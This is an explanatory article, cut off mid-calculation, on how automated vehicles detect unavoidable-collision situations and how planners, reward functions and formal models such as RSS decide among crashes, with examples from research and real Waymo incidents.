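# How autonomous vehicles should choose when every available action leads to a collision

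## What does it mean for a vehicle to have no collision-free action?

An automated vehicle repeatedly predicts where each possible movement would lead and carries out the one with the best score. The score rewards progress, comfort, obedience to traffic law and distance from other road users. Choosing movements by this score is the vehicle's normal driving policy. In ordinary traffic, at least one movement avoids a crash, so the score only has to rank safe options. Occasionally, another road user does something sudden and every remaining movement leads to a collision. Engineers did not design the score for that case, and they and philosophers have argued for more than a decade about what should replace it.

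*Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (de Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation in which a vehicle has no collision-free action. A car weighing about two tonnes is travelling in its lane when two pedestrians step into the street ahead. It cannot stop in time, so it starts to pass them through the opposite lane, but an oncoming car then appears directly in front of it. Barriers line the outer edge of the pavement, so the vehicle can only hit the oncoming car, the pedestrians or a barrier. The researchers had to force this situation by making the oncoming car jump forward in a single time step. When that car started 100 metres away and drove normally, the vehicle got round the pedestrians and back into its lane.

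A vehicle is in a dilemma situation when it predicts that every action open to it ends in a collision. The first second of the scene is not a dilemma, because the other lane is still free when the pedestrians step out, even though braking can no longer prevent a collision. The normal driving policy is sufficient as long as one collision-free action remains. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore treat a state in which only a swerve will work as risky, but not necessarily as a dilemma.

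A vehicle that takes such an escape has a near miss. In 19 test runs reported in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the vehicle avoided a crash, but less than 1.5 seconds passed between one road user leaving the shared patch of road and the other reaching it. All 19 runs began with at most 1.64 seconds to impact, while crash-free runs that began with more time kept a gap of at least 4.2 seconds. Seven runs ended in a crash, and in each of them the vehicle's average braking was weaker than avoiding the crash required. A crash alone is therefore poor evidence that the vehicle had no collision-free action, because it may have had one and braked too gently.

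In a forced collision, every action leads to a crash, and the car's choice of action makes almost no difference to who gets hit or how hard, so a rule for choosing is little help. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, describes a car waiting at a traffic signal with queued vehicles on every side while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Goodall notes that the car might still soften the impact by manoeuvring. To that extent it has a choice, so the boundary between a forced collision and a real choice is a matter of degree.

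People who build tests for driving software also need to separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones, but they use cruder criteria. *ReactBench-AD*, a 2026 benchmark that inserts hazards into a vehicle's path, counts a collision as unavoidable if no constant rate of braking up to 8 m/s² along the vehicle's existing path would prevent it within four seconds. Such cases arose only at a look-ahead time of half a second, where they made up 22% and 28% of the samples in the benchmark's two datasets. This test ignores steering, so it would classify the crash with the pedestrians as unavoidable while the next lane was still empty.

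*Teach-to-Crash* (2026), a method for generating crashes in simulation, counts a collision as avoidable if, at some point shortly beforehand, the vehicle had 5 metres of space to the side, or more space ahead than its stopping distance plus 1.5 metres. At the assumed braking rate of 6.5 m/s², a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h needs a little over 16 metres ahead to meet the second condition. In one test set-up, 84% of the crashes the method provoked in a learned driving controller were avoidable by this standard, compared with 40% for the simulator's built-in autopilot. The standard can count unavoidable crashes as avoidable, because it does not calculate whether the vehicle could reach the free space in time. Even so, the figures suggest that many simulated crashes are ordinary driving failures, which call for better driving rather than a rule for choosing between crashes.

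### How the vehicle plans

Most planning software divides driving into three layers, following a scheme that John Michon proposed for human drivers in 1985. The strategic layer picks the route. The tactical layer follows that route by deciding whether to wait, change lane or pass, given what other road users are doing. The operational layer turns those decisions into steering, throttle and brake commands. Choosing between collisions is a tactical decision. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura et al., 2023) points out that the tactical layer is the one that takes account of nearby road users, and that its output distributes risk among them. It also notes that end-to-end planners are an exception, because they go from sensor data to driving commands through a single learned model and have no separate tactical layer to reprogram.

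The tactical layer in de Moura and colleagues' simulation is a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model for making a sequence of choices under uncertainty.

A state describes the vehicle at one instant with five numbers, two for its position and one each for heading, speed and steering angle. An action is a pair of commands, one for acceleration and one for how fast the steering angle changes. Three accelerations and five steering rates make fifteen possible actions, and the vehicle holds each one it chooses for half a second before choosing again. In the model, most actions have an 80% chance of leading to the intended state and a 10% chance of leading to each neighbouring one. A policy here is a table that lists the best action for every state.

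To fill in the table, the software gives each state a value:

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $P$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The software repeats the calculation until the values settle, then selects the action with the highest value in each state.

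$R$ therefore contains all of the vehicle's goals. In this design, one part measures performance: how far the vehicle has strayed from its planned path, how far its heading is off, and how long it will take to arrive. The other part measures consequences. It penalises the vehicle for speeding, entering the opposite lane and mounting the pavement. It adds another penalty when the vehicle predicts that someone will be inside a safety zone around it, adjusted for whether the two are converging. De Moura and colleagues set the traffic-law and proximity penalties about a factor of ten apart so that the software would not trade a traffic offence against a possible collision. They tuned the weights by hand.

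This reward does not depend on what type of road user is near the vehicle, so a pedestrian inside the safety zone reduces it as much as a lorry in the same place moving the same way. This does little harm as long as the vehicle can keep clear of both.

### Changing the criteria

The original algorithm gave every collision the same fixed penalty, whoever the vehicle hit, which becomes a problem when no action avoids a collision. In the opening scene, hitting the oncoming car, the pedestrians or the barrier would incur the same penalty, so the policy would have no basis for choosing among them. Using the performance terms to break the tie would be worse, because they favor staying on the path and in the lane, and the pedestrians are straight ahead. De Moura and colleagues warned of this sort of outcome when they wrote that criteria made for common driving could produce "morally unjustifiable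 results".

They propose a criteria switch, an idea the 2023 chapter restates. When the vehicle predicts that every available action would lead to a collision, the software should stop ranking actions by driving performance and instead rank them by the harm they would cause and how that harm would be distributed among the people involved. Designers must also decide how the software should detect this situation, and whether it should then minimise the total harm or protect whoever stands to suffer most.

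Evans and colleagues give a reason for distinguishing dilemma situations from normal driving. Everyone on the road has a claim to safety. In normal driving the vehicle can satisfy all these claims, perhaps by slowing down or leaving a cyclist more room. In a dilemma situation it cannot, so something must determine whose claim gives way, even if only by default. General principles for good design, such as transparency or accountability, do not settle whose claim that should be.

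Whether the software finds a collision-free action depends partly on which actions its designers give it to search. If it searches only fifteen, it may report a dilemma when a sixteenth, such as a slightly sharper turn, would have avoided the collision. It may also report one because it has mispredicted what someone else will do. The project's own papers also define a dilemma slightly differently. De Moura and colleagues count only collisions. The longer 2020 article gives the vehicle three duties, to protect its passengers, to protect other road users and to obey traffic law, and calls for ethical deliberation if every available action breaks at least one of them. Read literally, that would include a vehicle that can avoid a crash only by crossing a solid line, although the article also puts avoiding harm before obeying the traffic code. The narrower definition is more useful, since few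 people would find it hard to choose between crashing and crossing a solid line.

### Where the proposal came from

Goodall, then a transport researcher in Virginia, knew of no published work on how highly automated vehicles should crash when he wrote his 2014 paper. He argued that these vehicles will almost certainly crash even if they work perfectly, that some of their decisions before a crash have a moral component, and that there is no obvious way to encode human morals in software.

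In Goodall's main example, an automated vehicle is on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. It can swerve off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving nobody else. It can hit the bus head-on, causing a moderate crash. Or it can try to squeeze past on the right, which works if the bus driver corrects in time and otherwise ends in a severe crash. Goodall suggested scoring each option by multiplying the severity of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If, for illustration, a severe crash counts as 10, a moderate one as 4, and no crash as 0, squeezing past is better than the head-on crash only if the bus driver has more than a 60% chance of correcting in time. Goodall describes that chance as low. In his view, assigning the severity values is the morally difficult part.

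The bus example also shows a problem with the definition of a dilemma situation. One of the three options might avoid a crash, so it is not strictly true that every action leads to a collision. Any working system needs some way to handle a small chance of escape. If it counts every option with such a chance as collision-free, the normal driving policy stays active and may choose an action that will probably end in a crash.

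The French AVEthics project turned the general idea into an algorithm. Its members were the roboticists Nelson de Moura and Raja Chatila, the philosophers Katherine Evans and Stéphane Chauvier, and Ebru Dogan of the VEDECOM transport institute. In their two 2020 papers, the vehicle uses the ethical calculation only in dilemma situations. In the 2023 revision, by the same group without Dogan, the vehicle still switches to an ethical calculation in dilemmas, but the strength of each person's claim to safety also influences how much room the vehicle gives them in ordinary traffic.

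### How it differs from the trolley problem

Newspapers and many philosophers have compared this situation to the trolley problem. In the best-known version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Nyholm and Smids argued in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) that the two problems differ in important ways.

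One difference is that the bystander knows exactly who will die on each track, while a vehicle can only estimate what will happen. The pedestrian may jump back, the other driver may brake, and the vehicle's own swerve may not go as planned. The bystander also has only two options, while even the simple simulated vehicle has fifteen, which differ in the speed and angle of impact as well as in who gets hit.

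The timing of the decision is also different for an automated vehicle. A human driver in the opening scene would have to make a snap judgement, and the law makes some allowance for that, as Davnall (2019) notes in setting out the argument in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory*. The bystander at the switch likewise works out what should happen and what to do in the same instant. An automated vehicle's software has a second or two to act, but it applies logic that, in Goodall's words, somebody "developed and coded months or years ago". Those people had time to deliberate, so they cannot excuse their choices as snap judgements.

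The trolley problem also leaves out responsibility. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) recalls the student who asks whether the person who pulls the switch would go to jail. The teacher says to set that question aside, which nobody can do after a real crash. The people at risk in a crash are also not always equally blameless, as the people on the tracks are. In the opening scene, the pedestrians stepped into the road and the oncoming driver may have done nothing wrong. Philosophers still dispute whether trolley cases help settle what vehicles should do, and these differences don't show that the cases are useless. They do mean that an answer to the trolley problem would not settle how a vehicle should choose when it cannot avoid a collision.

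### Who makes the moral choice

Evans and colleagues argue in the 2023 chapter that the vehicle makes no moral judgement, because people write the rule in advance. They imagine a coffee machine that needs no coin and serves whomever its program selects. People eventually notice that it gives coffee to young men and never to old women. The machine has no concept of age or sex, but its customers can still reasonably call the result discrimination, and the remedy is to change the program. The same applies to an automated vehicle, with higher stakes. The designers, manufacturers and others who develop and deploy it remain responsible for what it does in a dilemma.

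The chapter bases part of this case on the broader claim that computers manipulate symbols without understanding what they mean. Philosophers have disputed that claim for decades, but the conclusion about responsibility does not need it. Someone who believes that a machine could understand harm can still hold the people who chose its crash rule responsible for that choice.

The argument is harder to make for end-to-end planners, because nobody writes a crash rule for them. Training determines what the vehicle does in the last second before a crash. Its makers chose how to train it and chose to put it on the road, so it is hard to see who else should answer for the result, but an investigator may find no line of code in which they made the decision. In 2014, Goodall warned of a version of this problem, in which a manufacturer could hide a preference for its own passengers inside a neural network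 and only long-term crash statistics would reveal it.

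## Why can careful driving not prevent every such situation?

However well a car drives, it needs room to stop. After a hazard comes into view, the car keeps its full speed $v$ for a delay of $t$ seconds before the brakes take hold. It then slows at a rate $a$ until it stands still. The total distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

If a car takes 0.2 seconds to start braking, much less than a human driver needs, and then brakes hard at 8 m/s², it stops from 30 km/h (8.3 m/s) in about 6 metres. It covers 1.7 metres before the brakes engage and 4.3 metres while braking. From 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) it needs nearly 15 metres, 2.8 before the brakes engage and 12.1 while braking.

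Now suppose a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead of the car travelling at 50 km/h. The delay uses up 2.8 metres and leaves 7.2 for braking, so the speed at impact is

$$\sqrt{13.9^2 - 2\times 8\times 7.2}\approx 8.8\ \text{m/s}$$

or about 32 km/h. A car with no delay at all would still hit the pedestrian at about 21 km/h. Steering may not help either. Without braking, the car reaches the pedestrian in 0.72 seconds. If it swerves for the last 0.52 of those seconds with the same 8 m/s² of grip, it moves about 1.1 metres sideways, a little over half its own width. That could be enough to miss someone at the edge of its path, provided nobody is in the space it moves into.

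Had the car been travelling at 40 km/h, it would have stopped in 9.9 metres, just short of the pedestrian. One could therefore argue that 50 km/h was too fast. Whether that is fair depends on how often the car would have to slow down for pedestrians who never step out.

### Inevitable collision states

Roboticists call a state from which every possible trajectory ends in a crash an inevitable collision state. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) gives a formal definition, written for aircraft but just as usable for cars:

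$$\mathcal{X}_{ICS}=\{x \mid \forall \eta\in\Gamma(x,\infty),\ \exists s\ge 0:\ \eta(s)\in\mathcal{X}^-\}$$

Here $\Gamma(x,\infty)$ is the set of all paths of unlimited length that the vehicle can physically follow from state $x$, $\eta$ is one such path, and $s$ is a distance along it. The set $\mathcal{X}^-$ contains the forbidden states, such as those in which the vehicle overlaps with a solid object. If at least one path avoids these states forever, $x$ is not in the set being defined.

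On a road, the forbidden states move because other road users move, whereas those for an aircraft near a mountain stay fixed. Whether a collision is inevitable therefore depends on what other road users do next. The vehicle can only predict this, so it may be in an inevitable collision state without detecting it.

To stay out of every such situation, a vehicle would always need a way to avoid a collision, whatever anyone nearby did. A person on the pavement can step into the road one metre ahead of a car. With the braking figures above, the car can stop within a metre only if it is travelling below about 10 km/h, so it would have to drive that slowly past every pedestrian and parked van.

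Careful driving cannot prevent every such situation, because other people can drive into even a stopped car. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, consider a car surrounded by other cars on a multi-lane road. No action it takes can ensure that none of them will hit it. The researchers remark that forbidding such positions "amounts to staying in the parking lot".

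A vehicle that tried to avoid every possible threat would create new ones. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, gives the example of a driver who approaches a stationary queue at speed and moves into an empty turning lane at the last moment. From the last car in the queue, this looks exactly like the start of a rear-end crash. A vehicle designed to guarantee safety would have to take evasive action many times a day, which Goodall calls impractical and dangerous. Engineers can only make inevitable collision states less likely.

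*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) tested a safety system on small-scale model cars. Predicting further ahead could meaningfully reduce the probability of a collision, but it also made the cautious backup controller take over from the normal one much more often.

### How a careful vehicle runs out of options

The simplest cause of an unavoidable collision is a sudden move by someone in plain view, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb or a driver swerving across the line. Goodall cites 256,000 crashes with wildlife, 73,000 with pedestrians and 51,000 with cyclists in the United States in 2000. Better automation would prevent some of these, but an animal can run into the road without warning.

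The second cause is a road user whom the vehicle cannot see in time. On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo robotaxi struck a child who ran from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using its own model, Waymo estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

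A quick response does not show that the car had been careful enough beforehand. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the car showed appropriate caution for its surroundings. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) notes that the crash happened within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby.

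Other drivers' errors can also use up the available space before the vehicle can respond. *Decentralized Modeling of Vehicular Maneuvers and Interactions at Urban Junctions* (2025) simulates a car that meets crossing traffic at about 50 km/h. Even with braking of 10 m/s², stronger than in the example above, the car needs 9.6 metres to stop after the brakes take hold. It enters the junction and hits the other vehicle. The researchers conclude that the car could not have avoided a collision even with perfect detection and the best possible response.

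Sometimes avoiding one crash causes another. In August, Metzger (2026) reported in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* that a Waymo car had braked to yield to a pedestrian and the driver behind had run into it. The Waymo had done nothing wrong, and police cited the other driver for following too closely. Similarly, in de Moura and colleagues' simulation, swerving around the two pedestrians puts the vehicle in front of an oncoming car.

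The last group of causes lies inside the vehicle. Goodall, following the roboticists Fraichard and Kuffner, lists hardware failures, software bugs, errors of perception and errors of reasoning. A vehicle may classify a pedestrian correctly but predict wrongly whether she is about to cross. If it detects the danger a second late, it may be unable to avoid a collision that it could have avoided a second earlier.

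*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* contains an example of internal failure. In three of its test cases, each run three times, the open-source driving software Autoware crashed without braking in six of the nine runs, although the braking needed to avoid a crash was within the testers' limit. In one of these cases, it failed to brake in a run that began 1.25 seconds from impact, but braked and avoided the crash in runs that began 1.26 and 1.28 seconds from impact.

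### What formal safety models guarantee

Since nobody can promise that a vehicle will never crash, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a weaker goal. A vehicle should never cause a crash, and it should be cautious enough to make up for reasonable mistakes by others. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), puts the legal duty of care into mathematical form. Under its five rules, a driver should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on right of way when others fail to give it. A driver should also take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash whenever possible without causing another.

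The first rule becomes a minimum distance between a rear car travelling at speed $v_r$ and a front car travelling at $v_f$:

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\text{rear}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{front}}}\right]_+$$

The first three terms add up to the distance that the rear car covers in the worst case, when it accelerates at the maximum rate $a_{\text{acc}}$ throughout its response time $\rho$, then brakes at the minimum rate $a_{\text{rear}}$. The last term is the front car's stopping distance if it brakes at $a_{\text{front}}$, the hardest braking that the rear car has to allow for. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

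For example, two cars might both be travelling at 50 km/h, with a response time of 0.2 seconds, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², and braking of 6 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one. The safe distance is then about 7.8 metres.

RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance, and under RSS, a situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) still uses this definition. Once a situation becomes dangerous, each car must make a "proper response", which for a rear car means braking at $a_{\text{rear}}$ or harder once the response time is over. The proof starts with the car in a safe position and shows, step by step, that every dangerous situation ends without contact, with either the distance restored or the car stopped. There are therefore no collisions if all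 road users respond properly and stay within the assumed limits.

The guarantee no longer holds when someone exceeds those limits. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 2.4 metres less than the model assumed. A rear car that brakes at only the assumed minimum of 6 m/s² will then hit it at about 19 km/h. The rear car may be able to brake harder, but the model no longer guarantees that this will be enough.

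Designers could protect against this by assuming that the front car might stop instantly. In the example, the required gap would grow from 7.8 to 19.8 metres, because the rear car would have to treat every car in front as already stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that normal traffic could not flow under that assumption. They want regulators to set reasonable values, and regulators would then in effect be deciding how much bad driving a vehicle must be ready for.

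RSS also covers the case where another driver fails to respond properly. The vehicle must then take evasive action if it can do so without breaching its duties to anyone else. The model predicts the other car's path by assuming that it keeps its current acceleration until it stops. If no permissible evasive manoeuvre exists, the vehicle need only make the basic response, which is usually to brake. In the scene with the pedestrians, this would seem to rule out swerving into the path of the oncoming car. RSS would thus determine an action from the vehicle's duties to each road user, without comparing how badly each crash would hurt people.

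RSS cannot prevent crashes like the one in Denver because of how it combines limits. The software calculates its response to each neighbouring car separately and then applies the strictest limit, which only works if the limits never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached too fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate for the one behind and brake for the one ahead. RSS therefore leaves the responsibility with the driver behind, and a car that follows its rules can still be hit from the rear.

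A situation that RSS classifies as dangerous is usually still far from an inevitable collision. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating test scenarios, replaces the cautious RSS distance with a shorter one, calculated by assuming instant reactions and full braking. Below that distance, braking alone cannot prevent a crash, but braking and steering together still might.

Other planners offer a similar guarantee about fault. *Reachability-based Trajectory Design via Exact Formulation of Implicit Neural Signed Distance Functions* (2024) guarantees only that the vehicle will not touch anything while it is moving. If another car hits the vehicle after it has stopped, the vehicle is considered not at fault, although the paper acknowledges that stopping can itself be unsafe. Goodall had already argued that avoiding blame is not enough, and that a vehicle should also try to protect the people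 whose mistakes caused the danger.

All these guarantees also depend on the vehicle working properly. The RSS proof covers the vehicle's decisions and assumes that its hardware and software run without error. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address sensing mistakes separately, through redundant sensors and statistical testing.

### Planning for people the vehicle cannot see

Hidden road users require a different kind of caution, because the vehicle has no position or speed to put into a formula. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes a planner that tracks everywhere a hidden road user could be. At each step, the planner adds every place the person or vehicle could have reached since the last step and removes any places it can now see are empty.

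The planner then considers a tree of possible futures. In the first, traffic moves as predicted and nobody emerges from a blind spot. In the others, someone comes out at a bad moment. The vehicle can drive as if the first future will happen, as long as it can still respond safely to the others. The published version adjusts only speed, so in practice the vehicle slows down near a blind spot and speeds up as it sees more. This is less cautious than assuming the worst throughout, because the planner takes into account what the vehicle will be able to see a moment later.

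Blocked views are a real problem for autonomous vehicles. Nyberg and colleagues cite three crashes from 2023 and 2024 in which a bus, a delivery truck or an SUV hid another road user from a Waymo vehicle. They also cite 11 occasions in 2023 when Apple's safety drivers had to take over because something blocked the test car's view.

They tested their planner only in simulation, and its guarantee holds only if the vehicle correctly detects everything in its line of sight and hidden road users obey the rules. A car with right of way that emerges from behind a bus is obeying the rules, but a child who runs out between parked cars may not be. Designers could allow for such children too, but the vehicle would then have to slow down beside every parked van, as in the 10 km/h example.

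### Could good driving make the problem disappear?

Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026) reports that David Twohig, an engineer who has worked for Waymo, considers it a myth that self-driving cars will face the trolley problem and have to choose a victim. He argues that, in theory, such a car could always prevent the accident. The French motoring site adds a sceptical "Really?".

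Twohig's view has considerable support. Before most inevitable collision states, there is a moment when the vehicle can still avoid a collision, and a lower speed often preserves that option. With the delay and braking assumed at the start of this section, the Waymo car in the Santa Monica crash, which slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before contact, had about 4.7 metres in which to react and brake. A car approaching at 16 mph would have stopped within that distance. The real delay and braking rate may have been different, so this does not show that the Waymo car was going too fast, but it does show why a question about a car's last second can become a question about how it approached the school. The Autoware failures also support Twohig, because the software only had to brake.

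The claim that careful driving can prevent these situations is weakest where the vehicle is already doing the safest thing available. In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) analysed 1,493 crashes that companies reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and June 2025. In each crash, the vehicle's automated driving system had been active within the 30 seconds before impact. The vehicle was stationary in about 60% of the crashes that happened with the system engaged. The automated vehicle was in front in 97% of 446 rear-end crashes.

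The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, describes two such crashes from 2026. In June, a Waymo car was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, when a speeding SUV crossed two lanes and hit it from behind, according to a filing to NHTSA that the register reproduces. The crash closely resembles Goodall's invented 2014 example of a car stuck at a signal as a truck approaches. *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash* describes a July collision in Las Vegas, where an SUV clipped a Waymo vehicle that was slowing for a stop sign. The SUV then hit a utility pole and travelled backwards into the Waymo, which had stopped by then.

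A filing in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* describes a collision in Miami Beach the same month that happened despite the Waymo car's caution. The car was moving slowly to give way to a pedestrian, and it stopped when another car pulled out from the far kerb. The other car began a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle flew into the front of the stationary Waymo.

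The crashes in Scottsdale, Las Vegas and Miami Beach were all forced collisions.

Two crashes that summer began with a human driver hitting a pedestrian. In Los Angeles on July 26, a car struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard, crossed the double yellow lines and hit the front left corner of a Waymo taxi. According to the filing summarised in The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, the pedestrian was seriously injured and two Waymo passengers were allegedly injured. Waymo said the pedestrian had been pushing a cart across the street, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026).

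In Dallas on August 7, a man died after a car hit him and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Ardary identifies the car as an SUV in *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo* (2026).

Both of these were probably forced collisions too, though this is less certain. A car has little warning that a driver who has just hit someone will swerve, and almost none that a person will be thrown across the road. Confirming that the collisions were forced would require knowing how much time each Waymo had to react and whether there was free space beside it.

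A Los Angeles crash in September comes closest to offering a choice. The filing in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* describes an SUV that sped across three lanes, against the direction of traffic, towards a Waymo car. The Waymo began to slow down, and the two collided head-on. The Waymo was moving and had time to respond, so it may have been able to influence the angle or speed of the crash. If no manoeuvre could have avoided the SUV, this was a dilemma situation. However, the filing doesn't mention anyone whom the Waymo would have endangered by swerving, so there is no sign that it had to weigh one person's safety against another's.

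The Santa Monica crash belongs in the same group. Once the child appeared, the car may have been unable to avoid contact, but braking greatly reduced the speed of impact. If so, the crash was a dilemma situation by definition, but an easy one, because the right action was to brake as hard as possible and nothing in Waymo's or NHTSA's account suggests that braking put anyone else at risk.

The crash reports therefore contradict Twohig's claim that a self-driving car can always prevent an accident. They do not contradict the narrower claim in the Caradisiac headline, that these cars will never choose who lives and who dies, because none of the crashes above clearly involved such a choice.

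### How often does a real choice arise?

The US crash data contain no estimate of how often an automated vehicle has to choose between victims. Wiacek sorts crashes by how the vehicles were moving and where they struck each other, so the categories do not record the options a vehicle rejected. A head-on crash in which the vehicle could have swerved into a cyclist would go into the same category as one on an otherwise empty road.

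Even with a count of such cases, it would be hard to calculate a rate per mile. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, notes that NHTSA's database is the only national collection of self-driving crashes. Companies must report their crashes to it but not their mileage, although Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

Simulations cannot establish how often vehicles on real roads will have to choose whom to hit. The shares of unavoidable crashes in *ReactBench-AD* and *Teach-to-Crash* come from scenes that researchers built to be dangerous, and a crash can be unavoidable without offering a choice of victim. Goodall argued in 2014 that situations calling for ethical judgement should arise steadily, since Americans drive 4.8 trillion kilometres a year. That is a good reason to expect some of these situations, but it is not enough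 to estimate how many occur each year.

A better estimate could come from recordings of ordinary traffic. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) sets out a way to find moments when a vehicle could not have avoided a collision. The method checks whether any path within the limits of tyre grip would have avoided all the surrounding vehicles. Their paths are already recorded, so no prediction is needed. Researchers would then need to check whether different manoeuvres at each of those moments would have hit different people.

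## How does the vehicle detect the situation and change its criteria?

The vehicle has a fraction of a second before a crash to predict whether any action would avoid a collision, whereas a researcher with a recording can check this afterwards. The 2020 algorithm by de Moura and colleagues is a detailed attempt at making this prediction. It detects dilemmas with the same model that guides the vehicle in normal driving, so any weakness in that model also affects what the vehicle treats as a dilemma.

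### The model behind the decision

The vehicle's state consists of its position $(x, y)$, heading $\theta$, speed $v$ and steering angle $\varphi$, and does not describe other road users. A separate process predicts their movements, and those predictions affect the vehicle only through the reward.

The three accelerations are $-c$, 0 and $c$, and the five steering rates are −40, −20, 0, 20 and 40 degrees per second. To find where an action leads, the software applies it to a simple model of a car whose tyres never slip:

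$$\dot x=v\cos\theta\cos\varphi,\qquad \dot y=v\sin\theta\cos\varphi,\qquad \dot\theta=\frac{v}{l}\sin\varphi$$

The length $l$ is the distance between the axles, 2.93 metres for the simulated car. The software tries all 15 actions from the current state, then all 15 again from each state it reaches, and continues to the end of its prediction horizon, which is four half-second steps in the basic version.

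The 80/10/10 probabilities apply only to steering. The two most extreme steering rates each have only one neighbour, so their split is 90/10. Acceleration always works as commanded, and the software has everyone's exact position.

The value of $c$ has a large effect on what counts as unavoidable. De Moura and colleagues list accelerations of −1, 0 and 1 m/s² for their dilemma runs, so the car could brake no harder than 1 m/s². It hit the pedestrian at between 3.1 and 4.5 m/s, depending on the rule in use. From 4 m/s, a car needs 8 metres to stop at 1 m/s², but only 1 metre at the 8 m/s² of hard braking on a real road. A car with ordinary brakes might therefore have avoided the collision.

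Written out, the reward is

$$R=\underbrace{w_{lat}\,q_{lat}+w_{dir}\,\Delta\theta+w_{eta}\,q_{eta}}_{\text{performance}}+\underbrace{s_{traf}+s_{prox}}_{\text{consequences}}$$

The performance part weights the distance from the planned path ($q_{lat}$), the heading error ($\Delta\theta$) and the arrival time ($q_{eta}$). The other two terms penalise traffic offences ($s_{traf}$) and having someone inside the safety zone ($s_{prox}$). At the front, that zone extends slightly beyond the car's braking distance, so the penalty starts roughly when braking in a straight line may no longer be enough.

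The proximity penalty also depends on how the chosen action changes the approach:

$$s_{prox}=c_{st}+w_v\,(\Delta v_{t+1}-\Delta v_t)$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the relative speed along the line between the two road users, which is negative when they are converging. Suppose $c_{st}$ is −100, $w_v$ is 10, and a pedestrian and the car are converging at 3 m/s. An action that raises the closing speed to 5 m/s scores $-100+10\times(-5+3)=-120$, and one that lowers it to 1 m/s scores −80. The reward is therefore higher for slowing or turning away, even when the pedestrian will be inside the zone either way.

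The Bellman update, the value formula given earlier, discounts later rewards by $\gamma$, which can undo the intended priority of safety over traffic law. If a traffic offence carries a penalty of 1 point now and a near approach carries a penalty of 10 points four steps later, a discount factor of 0.5 shrinks the later penalty to $10\times0.5^4\approx0.6$ points. The vehicle would then obey traffic law even though this leads to the near approach. In their 2020 article, Evans and colleagues therefore require that the priority of avoiding harm not depend on the discount rate.

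### Why the normal reward cannot choose between crashes

Suppose that a car has two actions left. If it goes straight on, it stays in its lane and hits a pedestrian. If it steers right, it mounts the pavement and hits a barrier. Every collision costs 1,000 points. Going straight costs another 2 points for performance, while steering right costs 12 for leaving the planned path and 50 for the pavement. The totals are

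$$R_{\text{straight}}=-1000-2=-1002$$

$$R_{\text{right}}=-1000-12-50=-1062$$

The software keeps the vehicle going straight, and the vehicle hits the pedestrian. A bigger collision penalty would not help, because the same penalty appears in both totals and cancels when the software compares them.

This calculation follows the 2020 paper, which adds the collision penalty to the other terms of the reward. In the 2023 chapter, Evans and colleagues have the penalty replace all the other terms. Both actions then score exactly −1,000, and the choice depends on something arbitrary, such as which action is listed first.

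The tie breaks as soon as the outcomes are uncertain. If each action has a 10% chance of ending without contact, the average scores are

$$0.9\times(-1000)+0.1\times(-2)=-900.2$$

$$0.9\times(-1000)+0.1\times(-62)=-906.2$$

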